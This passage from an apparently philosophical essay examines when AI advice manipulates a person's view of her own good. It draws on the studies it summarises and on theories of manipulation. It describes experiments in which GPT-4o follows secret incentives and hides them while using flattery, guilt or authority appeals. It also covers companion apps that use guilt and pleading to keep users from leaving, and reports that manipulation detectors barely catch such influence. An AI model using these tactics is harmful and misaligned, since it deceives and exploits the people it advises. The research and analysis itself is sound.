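Concealed aims can be tested experimentally. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for advice. Participants chose a question about education or career, money, digital privacy, health and lifestyle, or relationships. One question was whether to spend more time on a career to earn more money or to improve one's quality of life. The researchers paired each question with a statement, such as "Overworking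 can improve life outcomes", and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In four of them, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions never to reveal it. The incentive was harmful in two of these, such as making the user dependent on the AI, and benign in the other two, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. At each turn the model could use a tactic such as flattery, guilt or an appeal to authority. In the remaining two conditions, a neutral assistant gave balanced pros and cons. In half of the six conditions, the model also had a profile of the participant's personality and values. On the hidden-influence account, the model is manipulative in the benign conditions too, because it conceals the same kinds of thing as in the harmful ones.

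Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction across all six conditions, including the neutral ones. This average therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hidden incentives. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of steering. A smaller replication, with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found an average movement of 15.8 points.

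Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best result accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, and adding participants' profiles did not consistently help. Scores from existing tools for detecting manipulative or deceptive language were almost unrelated to how much people's ratings changed. A general rating of persuasiveness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.14. Searching the transcripts for guilt and flattery would therefore reveal little about which conversations had changed people's minds.

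### Testing disclosure

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a disclosure much more specific than a general notice. They recruited 488 people in the United States and adapted the agent from the earlier study to run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always have a harmful incentive. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics.

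After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the type of pressure in the latest message. It then tagged every later reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted and read how the tactic might affect them and what hidden incentive it might serve. DISARM also kept a running summary of the whole conversation. The interface supplied most of what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say a target needs to know, though it did not identify a real company behind the agent.

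People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, and people using DISARM moved 3.3 points. Part of the rise in both groups may have nothing to do with the conversations, because the researchers offered participants topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same thing again. But this cannot easily explain the 12-point difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

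The result supports the idea that much of this influence depends on concealment. However, once participants learned that the chatbot was manipulating them, they may have distrusted everything it said, including its good points, rather than seen through its tactics. Smith and colleagues did not test the interface on an honest assistant, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They also tested the notice, tags and summary together, so the study does not show what a notice would do alone.

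Awareness did not always lead to resistance. DISARM users simply carried on the conversation in about 40 per cent of their messages, and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. During the design of the interface, one interviewee had described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". That person could already partly see the aim, and the tags also showed the method.

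Late disclosure was less effective than early disclosure. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the agent's hidden incentive. People from the ordinary chat then lowered their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while DISARM users then rated it at 3.2. The researchers did not measure the original belief again afterward, so they don't know whether it moved back.

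The interface also relied on information that a real user would lack. Before each reply, the agent recorded the tactic and incentive it was going to use, and DISARM drew its tags from that record. An operator with something to hide would not provide such a record, and in the unplanned drift there would be no plan to record. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

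Neither study directly measured beliefs about a person's own good. DISARM's eight statements included claims that AI can help with decision making and that companies generally act in users' best interests. The closest to Maya's case were "Overworking can lead to better outcomes" and "Optimization is necessary for achievement", which 73 of the 238 DISARM users discussed. Smith and colleagues asked how true each statement was "for you", which brings the question closer to a person's own life. But someone can change their mind about whether overwork leads to better outcomes without changing their idea of what a better outcome is. Maya changes her idea of a better outcome after living by it for eight years. That commitment might make her harder to persuade than a participant who picked a topic from a list, though months of conversation might change her views more than a single session. Neither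 study followed its participants beyond that session.

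## Is manipulation the exploitation of a weakness?

On the vulnerability account, manipulation exploits a weakness in the target. A guilt trip can therefore work on someone who recognises it, because recognising the tactic does not make a person less sensitive to guilt.

### Rudinow's definition

Joel Rudinow gave an early version of this view in 1978. He first proposed that attempting to manipulate someone means trying to influence their behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness, since the latter includes manipulative pressure.

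Suppose a woman tells her business partner that she will leave the firm if he sells its building. She is pressuring him, but he can weigh losing her against the sale and decide. Suppose instead that she knows he can't bear anyone being angry with him, and she stops speaking to him until he drops the sale. Only her silence counts as manipulation under the final definition.

The word "supposed" means that the influencer only has to believe the weakness exists. If the partner turns out not to care about the silence, she has still tried to manipulate him. The definition is therefore hard to apply to an AI assistant, which may not suppose anything about its user.

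In another of Rudinow's cases, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to do so. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, yet he did not deceive the psychiatrist. All he used against her was a rule she had to follow, and it would be odd to call that a weakness of hers.

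The definition also does not explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion, but teenagers can press a friend to smoke without deceiving anyone. Robert Noggle answers that people yield to manipulative pressure through weakness of will, which he counts as a kind of mistake.

### Pressure that a person could resist

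Other philosophers treat pressure as manipulative in its own right. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice, but is intimidated and agrees because agreeing seems likely to keep the relationship good. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so this is not coercion.

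Joel Feinberg similarly ranks ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercive pressure and persuasion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver instead define manipulation by the influencer's purpose. Influence becomes manipulative, in their view, when its main aim is no longer to convince someone in good faith but to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by putting pressure on that person's motives.

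These accounts differ from Rudinow's on the physician. Faden, Beauchamp and King say that he manipulates the patient even though the patient could refuse. On Rudinow's definition, the physician manipulates the patient only if he is relying on a weakness, such as a fear of authority, that he expects the patient to be unable to overcome. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people, so cases of pure trickery are not counterexamples to their view.

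The pressure accounts fit the openly pressing dialogue better than any account considered so far. The assistant may begin by trying to convince Maya, but by the tenth repetition it can only wear her down. Rudinow's definition covers this too, although the weakness here is tiredness that the assistant has caused. Michael Cholbi suggests that targets whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

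But pressure is better at producing consent than belief. The patient can take a pill to please the physician, but people can't simply decide to believe something to please someone. A person who is tired of arguing usually says "all right, you win" and goes on thinking what they thought before. Maya's exhaustion therefore does not fully explain why she comes to believe that a quieter life would be better for her. She may have mistaken tiredness for agreement, or she may find it more comfortable to think that the assistant convinced her than that she gave in. In either case, the pressure changes her view of her own good only because she misreads what happened.

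### What counts as a weakness?

A weakness can be a lasting trait, such as a craving for approval or a habit of doubting one's own judgement, or a passing state, such as grief, loneliness or exhaustion. These states can make a normally confident person easy to sway, and Maya is in such a state on the night of the rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who have little social power or are financially desperate may be easier to pressure, and that some tactics create the weakness they exploit. Gaslighting, for example, makes people doubt their own judgement, which leaves them more open to further manipulation.

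Cognitive biases are harder to classify because almost everyone has them. Ms Jackson reacted to the wording of her doctor's statistic as many people would. If an ordinary bias is a weakness, the account can explain why the doctor's wording was manipulative. But then almost all advice involves a weakness. The account therefore needs a way to distinguish exploiting a weakness from merely affecting someone who has one.

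The one-sided dialogue works because Maya trusts her adviser and assumes that an adviser would mention the editor's interest if it mattered. Her trust is not a defect, since someone who trusted no advisers would have to work everything out alone and would probably live worse.

A defender of the account could say that "weakness" means any way in which a person is open to harm, including reasonable trust, or could treat the abuse of trust as deception, which Rudinow's definition already covers. The second reply works for both the one-sided dialogue and the one with the undisclosed purpose if the assistant gives a false impression of impartiality. But an assistant could be honest about its leanings and still rely on Maya to accept a poor argument because the assistant made it. That assistant deceives nobody, so the account needs the broader sense of "weakness" to include it.

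### Consoling someone and exploiting them

Suppose a friend visits Maya after the rejection and tells her that one publisher's decision doesn't make her a bad writer. Maya is upset, so the friend's words affect her more than they would have the week before. If any influence that works better because of a weakness is manipulation, the friend is manipulating her.

Shlomo Cohen accepts a conclusion of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes more smoothly. He does not think this is bad, and he denies that manipulation is typically bad. Anyone who uses "manipulation" as a criticism will want to distinguish the friend from someone who exploits Maya.

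Timing alone cannot distinguish a friend from someone exploiting Maya's distress, because people also offer comfort when someone is upset. The friend would be glad if Maya slept well and felt stronger in the morning, even if the comforting words then had no effect, whereas the exploiter needs her to decide before the distress passes. We can therefore ask whether whoever is exerting the influence would willingly make the same case a week later. The assistant in the ill-timed dialogue would, which counts in its favour unless it chose that night because its case would be more persuasive then.

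It also matters whether Maya can return to the question. Telling her "Don't decide anything tonight" leaves it open. Helping her tell the editor that evening that there will be no new version may close it, even if the assistant is just as gentle. Beliefs about one's own good are a difficult case because Maya can reconsider hers at any time but may not. A person who is content with a conclusion, like the traveller who has learned to prefer Minsk, has little reason to reopen it. An adviser could therefore raise the question again when she is feeling better.

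Who benefits is useful evidence of manipulation, but it is not conclusive. An influencer who profits from someone's weakness has a motive to exploit it that a friend who gains nothing does not. But many would still call it manipulation to play on someone's fear entirely for their own good. Gain does not prove exploitation either, since a grief counsellor earns a living by talking to people who are grieving.

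These considerations suggest that an assistant consoles someone when it tries to relieve their weakness, and exploits them when it depends on that weakness. That rule is reasonable for a single evening, but it fails in the case of unplanned drift. Each time the assistant gives Maya permission to leave the book alone, she feels better, and the reply looks like consolation. Over several months, however, the replies shape her view of her own good, mostly on bad evenings, though no single reply exploited her.

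The table compares Rudinow's final definition with the pressure accounts. It again assumes that an assistant or its operator can intend things.

| Dialogue | Weakness involved | Rudinow's definition | Pressure accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Only ordinary trust | No | No |
| One-sided | Trust that the advice is complete | Yes, if the omission deceives her | No |
| Ill-timed | Distress | Only if it chose the night for its effect | No |
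| Openly pressing | Tiredness that the assistant causes | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed purpose | Trust that the advice is impartial | Yes, as deception | No |
| Unplanned drift | Wish for relief on bad evenings | No, since nobody set out to use it | No |

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some AI companion apps, which offer ongoing conversation with an artificial friend or partner, use pressure of this kind when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps reply when users say goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They classified the replies by hand.

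In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used one. The tactics appeared after very short conversations, so they did not depend on the companion having built a relationship with the user.

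The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who spent 15 minutes chatting with a companion called Jessie. Each participant chose a farewell message and received either a neutral goodbye or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The effect size in the table is the difference in the number of messages sent between participants who received that tactic and those who received the neutral goodbye, in standard deviations.

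| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Not applicable | 0.23 | Not applicable |
| Hinting at something more to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13.4% | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 0.53 |
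| Pleading that it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tested tactics also kept people in the chat longer. Participants stayed an average of 16 seconds after the neutral goodbye and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing."

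These results support the claim that pressure can change what people do without convincing them. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and about 43 per cent answered politely. One reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". Anger helped explain why participants sent more messages, often to complain or correct the companion, and curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Participants did not stay because they expected to enjoy it.

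The results give less support to the idea that the pressure worked through a weakness. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember?" appeals most directly to sympathy and guilt, but it had the smallest effect, and guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. The most effective reply was a hint that relied on curiosity, which is hardly a weakness, although a companion that can produce such hints indefinitely might turn it into one. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not seem to depend on much attachment.

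The hint also worked partly because people did not recognise it as manipulative. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived a manipulative intention. In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it pleaded, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, averaged 43, so it did not measurably put people off.

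De Freitas and colleagues did not compare lonely participants with others, and their longest conversation before the farewell lasted 15 minutes. Guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The experiments also measured minutes and messages, not beliefs. Staying an extra minute does not mean that a user has come to think that talking to a companion makes life go well. But a user who stays longer every evening may see less of their friends and later decide that they never needed them much. Counting messages after a single farewell would not detect this change in the user's view of their own good.

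### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law also treats some uses of a person's vulnerability as manipulation. The first two practices prohibited by Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* dates the start of these prohibitions to 2 February 2025. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a 2026 regulation added two more prohibitions to the article, effective 2 December 2026.

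Article 5(1)(a) applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not any special technique.

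The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on both provisions in February 2025, leaving authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Article 5(1)(b) does not list grief, loneliness or low mood. It could cover them indirectly, for example if a lasting depression amounts to a disability or an old person's isolation is due to age. A healthy person with a steady income who is miserable after a rejection has none of the listed vulnerabilities. The law protects some groups whose vulnerability tends to last, but many of the states that matter in a conversation about how to live can affect anyone.

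Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to cover such states. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Distress on the night of a rejection could be one such factor. The Commission also says that the prohibition covers people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. This agrees with the vulnerability account and conflicts with the hidden-influence account, so the dialogue that uses open pressure could qualify.

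The provider also doesn't need to intend any of this. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them well during training, which is close to the unplanned drift. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harms that are reasonably likely.

The requirement of significant harm excludes far more cases. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission looks at how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Brief and reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often, so an extra minute in a companion app is unlikely to qualify as significant harm. But the Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages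 behaviour resembling addiction, which could lead to harms including suicidal behaviour. It adds that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious.

Maya's case would be difficult to bring even if the assistant had deliberately used her distress. She would have to show that this impaired her ability to make an informed decision, that she would otherwise have gone on writing, and that she suffered significant harm. If she became seriously depressed after abandoning the book, a regulator could cite that as harm. If she is content with her evenings and sees her friends again, the only harm left to allege is the loss of the novel, and whether that loss made her life worse is the question she and the assistant were discussing.

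## Is manipulation leading someone into error, when the good is disputed?

Several philosophers define manipulation as leading someone into error, so whether giving up the novel made Maya's life worse matters to them as well as to regulators. On their account, manipulation violates norms that apply to the target's mind, whereas Klenk looks for a norm on the influencer's conduct. Their account explains why consoling Maya differs from exploiting her. A friend who calms her after a rejection helps her see it in proportion, while someone who feeds her despair distorts her view of it.

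### Ideals for belief, desire and emotion

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a person further from them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to all and only the beliefs relevant to their situation. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and make facts stand out in proportion to their importance.

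A charity that hides how much of its income it spends on salaries and other overheads leaves donors without a relevant belief. Satan tempts the fasting Christ by reminding him that he could turn stones into bread. Christ already knows this, and Satan is trying to make him want food more than he thinks he should. In another of Noggle's cases, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up the lay-offs that Jill fears at work. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack hopes it will make her give way.

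Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the direction in which the influencer tries to move someone, not by the technique. Describing starving children vividly is not manipulation if the speaker wants the listener to give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". By the same reasoning, the road safety film, which was a problem for the loose version of the bypassing account, is not manipulative.

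### Giving in as a mistake

Pressure is harder to explain as an attempt to cause error. In an example from Klenk, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Klenk objects that Mark is not trying to give her a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

Noggle (2020) argued in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically (against their own judgement of what is best). His 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, develops this into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, produced by trickery, or a weak-willed choice, produced by pressure.

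But yielding to pressure is not always weak-willed. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis that develops Noggle's earlier account, describes a child who asks for a toy day after day until his father buys it to get some peace. If the toy is cheap and the peace is worth a lot to him, the father may have chosen well. Carola may also be right to eat the lunch if she believes the threat. Noggle could answer that the father gets an hour's quiet but encourages more nagging next month, which he would regret on reflection. Some fathers do make that mistake, but it is hard to believe that nagging works only when someone makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing.

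In the openly pressing dialogue, the Mistake Account covers both a weak-willed concession made just to end the conversation and Maya's mistaking her tiredness for agreement.

### Whose standard makes it an error?

Noggle considers three standards for deciding what counts as an error: the influencer's, the target's and an objective one. In 1996 he chose the influencer's. He wanted manipulation to work like lying, where someone lies by asserting what they believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. He also thought a rule against manipulation would be of little use if people could not tell when they were breaking it. Claudia Mills uses the same standard in requiring that manipulators know their reasons are bad.

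This choice means that people who are sincere but badly wrong do not count as manipulators. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone if he thinks the fear is justified, though he adds that the racist's conduct may be worse than manipulation. Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who sincerely believes in the product and promotes it by non-rational means. Noggle replied that this advertiser is not manipulating anyone either.

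An assistant that is sincere throughout could therefore never manipulate Maya, even if it passed on a foolish theory of the good life to millions of people. But it would have to be sincere about more than its conclusion, because Noggle allows that someone can manipulate a person into a worse state of mind as a step towards a better one. If the assistant believes that Maya should stop writing, but hides the editor's request while knowing that it is relevant, it still manipulates her. It avoids manipulating her only if it also believes that the request is irrelevant.

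Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle does not make clear how far influencers must try to see things from the other person's position before deciding what is ideal for them. An assistant might believe that nobody should spend their evenings writing a novel, and never ask what writing means to Maya. Noggle's account would be more plausible if it required the assistant to ask. But Werner argues that in any account with a plausible and sufficiently definite requirement of this kind, it must matter whether the influencer's view of the ideal is valid.

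According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna's (2015) *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* uses an objective standard, which requires the mental state or reason to actually be faulty. *Manipulation and Influence* objects that doctors once taught in good faith that health depends on balancing four bodily fluids. If leading someone into objective error were enough for manipulation, those doctors would have manipulated their students. Since religions contradict one another, at least some sincere preachers would be manipulators too. Hanna can avoid much of this objection because he also requires the intentional use of non-rational means, which a teacher who explains the evidence does not use.

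His standard is still hard to apply to beliefs about the good. To say whether Maya's new belief is an error, we would need to know which theory of well-being is true and how it applies to her. A hedonist would judge by which life contains more pleasure, and someone who thinks achievement is good in itself might reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

The target's own standard fails in a different way. In one of Noggle's footnotes, two people compete for someone's affection over dinner. One mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the other, a chemist, will talk about it at length and annoy the person they both want to impress. The chemist may be grateful for such relevant news, but has still been manipulated. If leading people away from their current beliefs were manipulation, the balanced dialogue would also be manipulative, because Maya starts out believing that she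 should finish the book.

### Barnhill's condition

Anne Barnhill accepts Noggle's ideals but adds a condition about self-interest. In her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation makes someone fall short of the ideals in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or likely not to be in the present context. Klenk thinks a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils will notice it is manipulating them, even though the manager intends to benefit them and may well succeed.

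Applying the condition to Maya's case requires first deciding whether she should finish her novel, which is the question under discussion. The assistant's whole argument is that giving up the novel is in her interest. Her interest counts against calling the conversation manipulation if the assistant is right, and in favour if it is wrong.

The word "typically" partly avoids this problem, because it lets us judge a method by its usual results. Hiding relevant facts from people usually works against them, so we can judge that method without knowing how things turned out for Maya. But subtler methods are harder to judge. To find out whether gently encouraging people to lower their ambitions typically serves their interests, a researcher would have to count how many ended up better off, which requires a theory of well-being.

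### One life, two scores

Suppose Maya judges a life by just two things, achievement and a combination of rest and friendship, and scores each out of 10. Achievement has three quarters of the weight before the conversation and one quarter afterwards.

| Life | Achievement | Rest and friendship | Total by her earlier view | Total by her later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the novel | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
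| Giving it up | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

Giving up the novel scores ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4 by her earlier view and ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 10 = 8 by her later one. Her evenings would contain the same things whichever weights she used, so the higher score doesn't mean that the conversation made the quieter life twice as good for her. The two views use different scales, so we can compare only totals from the same view. Giving up the novel scores three points lower than keeping it by her earlier view and three points higher by her later one.

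Maya will approve of the change, since she now compares 8 with 5. But if the assistant had instead persuaded her to give achievement nine tenths of the weight, finishing the novel would score 7.6 and giving it up 2.8, and she would approve of that change too.

Maya's approval is therefore weak evidence that the conversation enlightened her. Suppose that such conversations are equally likely to enlighten people and to mislead them, and that 95 per cent of the enlightened and 90 per cent of the misled approve afterwards. Learning that Maya approves then raises the probability that she was enlightened from 50 per cent to only about 51. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever misled people approve almost as often as enlightened ones.

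### Adaptive preferences

A related literature discusses "adaptive preferences", which people form by adjusting to the options they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that people adjust this way without being aware of it, and that doing so relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He distinguished this from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. A preference based on learning should survive if the old options return, whereas an adapted one is likely to reverse. If an offer from a publisher would immediately revive Maya's longing to write, her contentment looks like an adaptive preference.

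Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people's lives are going, because people adapt to hardship. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discussed women who had come to accept low pay or a violent marriage as part of a woman's life. She proposed judging their situation by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to form relationships, instead of by what they had learned to want.

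Sen and Nussbaum show that people can be content while seriously deprived, but their remedy will not settle Maya's case. Hardly anyone doubts that illness and violence are bad for people, whereas Maya is choosing between two decent lives, and a list of basic capabilities allows both.

Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences have also shown how easily it can be misused. Elizabeth Barnes argues that when disabled people report that their lives go well, philosophers too readily dismiss those reports as mere adaptation. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) holds that people can have good reason to pursue goals they adapted to, provided they endorse those goals on reflection. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), criticizes only those adaptive preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, and warns against assuming that people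 who have them cannot choose for themselves.

These objections also apply to Maya. People who give up an ambition after repeated failure are sometimes fooling themselves and sometimes being sensible, and an observer who discounts everything Maya says afterwards could never find out which is true of her. Her earlier view could be doubted in the same way, since after eight years of work she may have come to value achievement partly so that those years would not seem wasted.

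She may also have held both views all along. In *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg points out that what people would want under ideal conditions differs from what they do want. She suggests it may be less misleading to admit that people have conflicting wants, such as a comfortable retirement and more income now. Maya wanted to see her friends long before she spoke to the assistant, so the conversation may have changed which want prevailed without giving her a new one.

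Designers of AI systems face this difficulty in practice. The AI alignment essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes human goals as under-determined and open to manipulation. It says that drawing a principled line between changing those goals by good counsel and by manipulation is very hard, and that the problem is unsolved.

### Judging how she got there

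One option is to judge how Maya reached her new view without deciding whether it is correct. Noggle's ideals already provide suitable standards: accurate facts, attention in proportion to importance, and emotions that fit the situation.

Facts are the easiest to check. Suppose that, without the editor's request in mind, Maya scores the achievement in finishing the novel at 4 instead of 8. By her earlier weights, finishing now scores ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 4, the same as giving up. The omission has removed the advantage of finishing, though her weights are unchanged. We can call this an error without deciding how much achievement matters, because the mistake is in the facts she is weighing.

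People can also recognise some errors by standards they have already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked laboratory participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, they could reconsider, and many changed the choice to fit the rule. The researchers could identify these mistakes without a theory of the good life. But rules of this kind require only consistency, and Maya could be consistent with either set of weights.

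Proportionate attention is harder to judge, because proportion depends on what matters. If the assistant spends an hour on Maya's lost friends and a minute on the editor, someone who values friendship above everything will see nothing wrong. Whether grief over an abandoned novel is excessive also depends on how much the novel was worth. Noggle admits that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant and no settled test of which emotion a situation calls for. But some cases are clear, such as Jill's fear of losing her job, which is irrelevant to a family visit on any plausible view of what matters in life.

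### Errors that every theory recognises

Another option is to count only errors that hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all recognise. Suppose the assistant convinces Maya that she was miserable on the days she wrote, when those were her happiest days. A hedonist will object that she has misjudged her own pleasure. A desire theorist will object that her new preference rests on false information. An objective list theorist will object that she is choosing between goods based on a false description of them.

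This approach sets a minimum standard that people can apply without agreeing about well-being, but it covers less than one might hope. James argued Jacques out of his faith so that Jacques would end his life, and the approach may not condemn even that. A desire theorist might have to accept the result if Jacques would still have wanted to die when fully informed.

It also misses influence that changes only how much weight a person gives to different considerations. The assistant could consistently describe ambition in terms of illness, with words like "obsession" and "compulsion", and rest in terms of recovery. Maya might then care less about achievement without believing anything false about either life. The theories disagree about whether that is an error.

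### Approval after an explanation

Maya's approval would be better evidence if she knew how her view had changed. John Christman proposed a test of this kind for autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to how it developed. Applying the test to Maya means telling her that the assistant left out the editor's request because it expected her to keep writing if it mentioned the request, and then asking whether she still accepts her new view.

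In the earlier example, approval was weak evidence that the conversation had enlightened someone, because misled people approved almost as often as enlightened ones. Suppose an explanation reduces approval from 95 to 90 per cent among enlightened people and from 90 to 40 per cent among misled people. If Maya still approves, the probability that the conversation enlightened her is now about 69 per cent. An explanation helps to the extent that misled people react to it differently from enlightened people.

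But Maya will judge the explanation using her new weights. She may say, "I'm glad it didn't mention the editor, or I'd still be at my desk." She would then be approving of the method because she likes the result. A fairer question is whether she would accept the same method from an adviser who wanted the opposite result, such as one who hid her publishers' rejections to keep her writing. If not, she has a reason to distrust how she reached her present view, even if she decides to keep it.

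Disapproval is not conclusive either. Someone may resent a friend's bluntness for years and still have learned something true from it. The test also depends on an accurate account of what happened, and the people best placed to give one may have reason to leave things out.

### The six dialogues

Maya reaches the same belief in all six dialogues, so asking whether that belief is objectively wrong, or whether it is bad for her, cannot distinguish the balanced dialogue from the others. An account that uses an objective standard or Barnhill's condition has to rely on something else to distinguish it.

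The table compares Noggle's 1996 account, which uses the influencer's standard, with two of the ways out. The comparison again assumes that an assistant or its operator can intend things.

| Dialogue | Did the influencer aim at what it saw as an error? | Did the process go wrong? | Would an explanation threaten her approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No, she already knows how it happened |
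| One-sided | Yes, if it thought the missing facts relevant | Yes, relevant facts were missing | Probably |
| Ill-timed | Only if it wanted distress to distort her judgement | Yes, if distress made the rejection loom too large | Perhaps, if she thinks distress misled her |
| Openly pressing | Yes, if it meant her to mistake tiredness for agreement | Yes, tiredness stood in for reasons | Perhaps, if she had not noticed the effect of tiredness |
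| Undisclosed purpose | Yes, if it thought its interest relevant or its advice bad | Yes, she could not judge the source | Probably |
| Unplanned drift | No | Yes, bad evenings counted for too much | Probably, if anyone could explain it |

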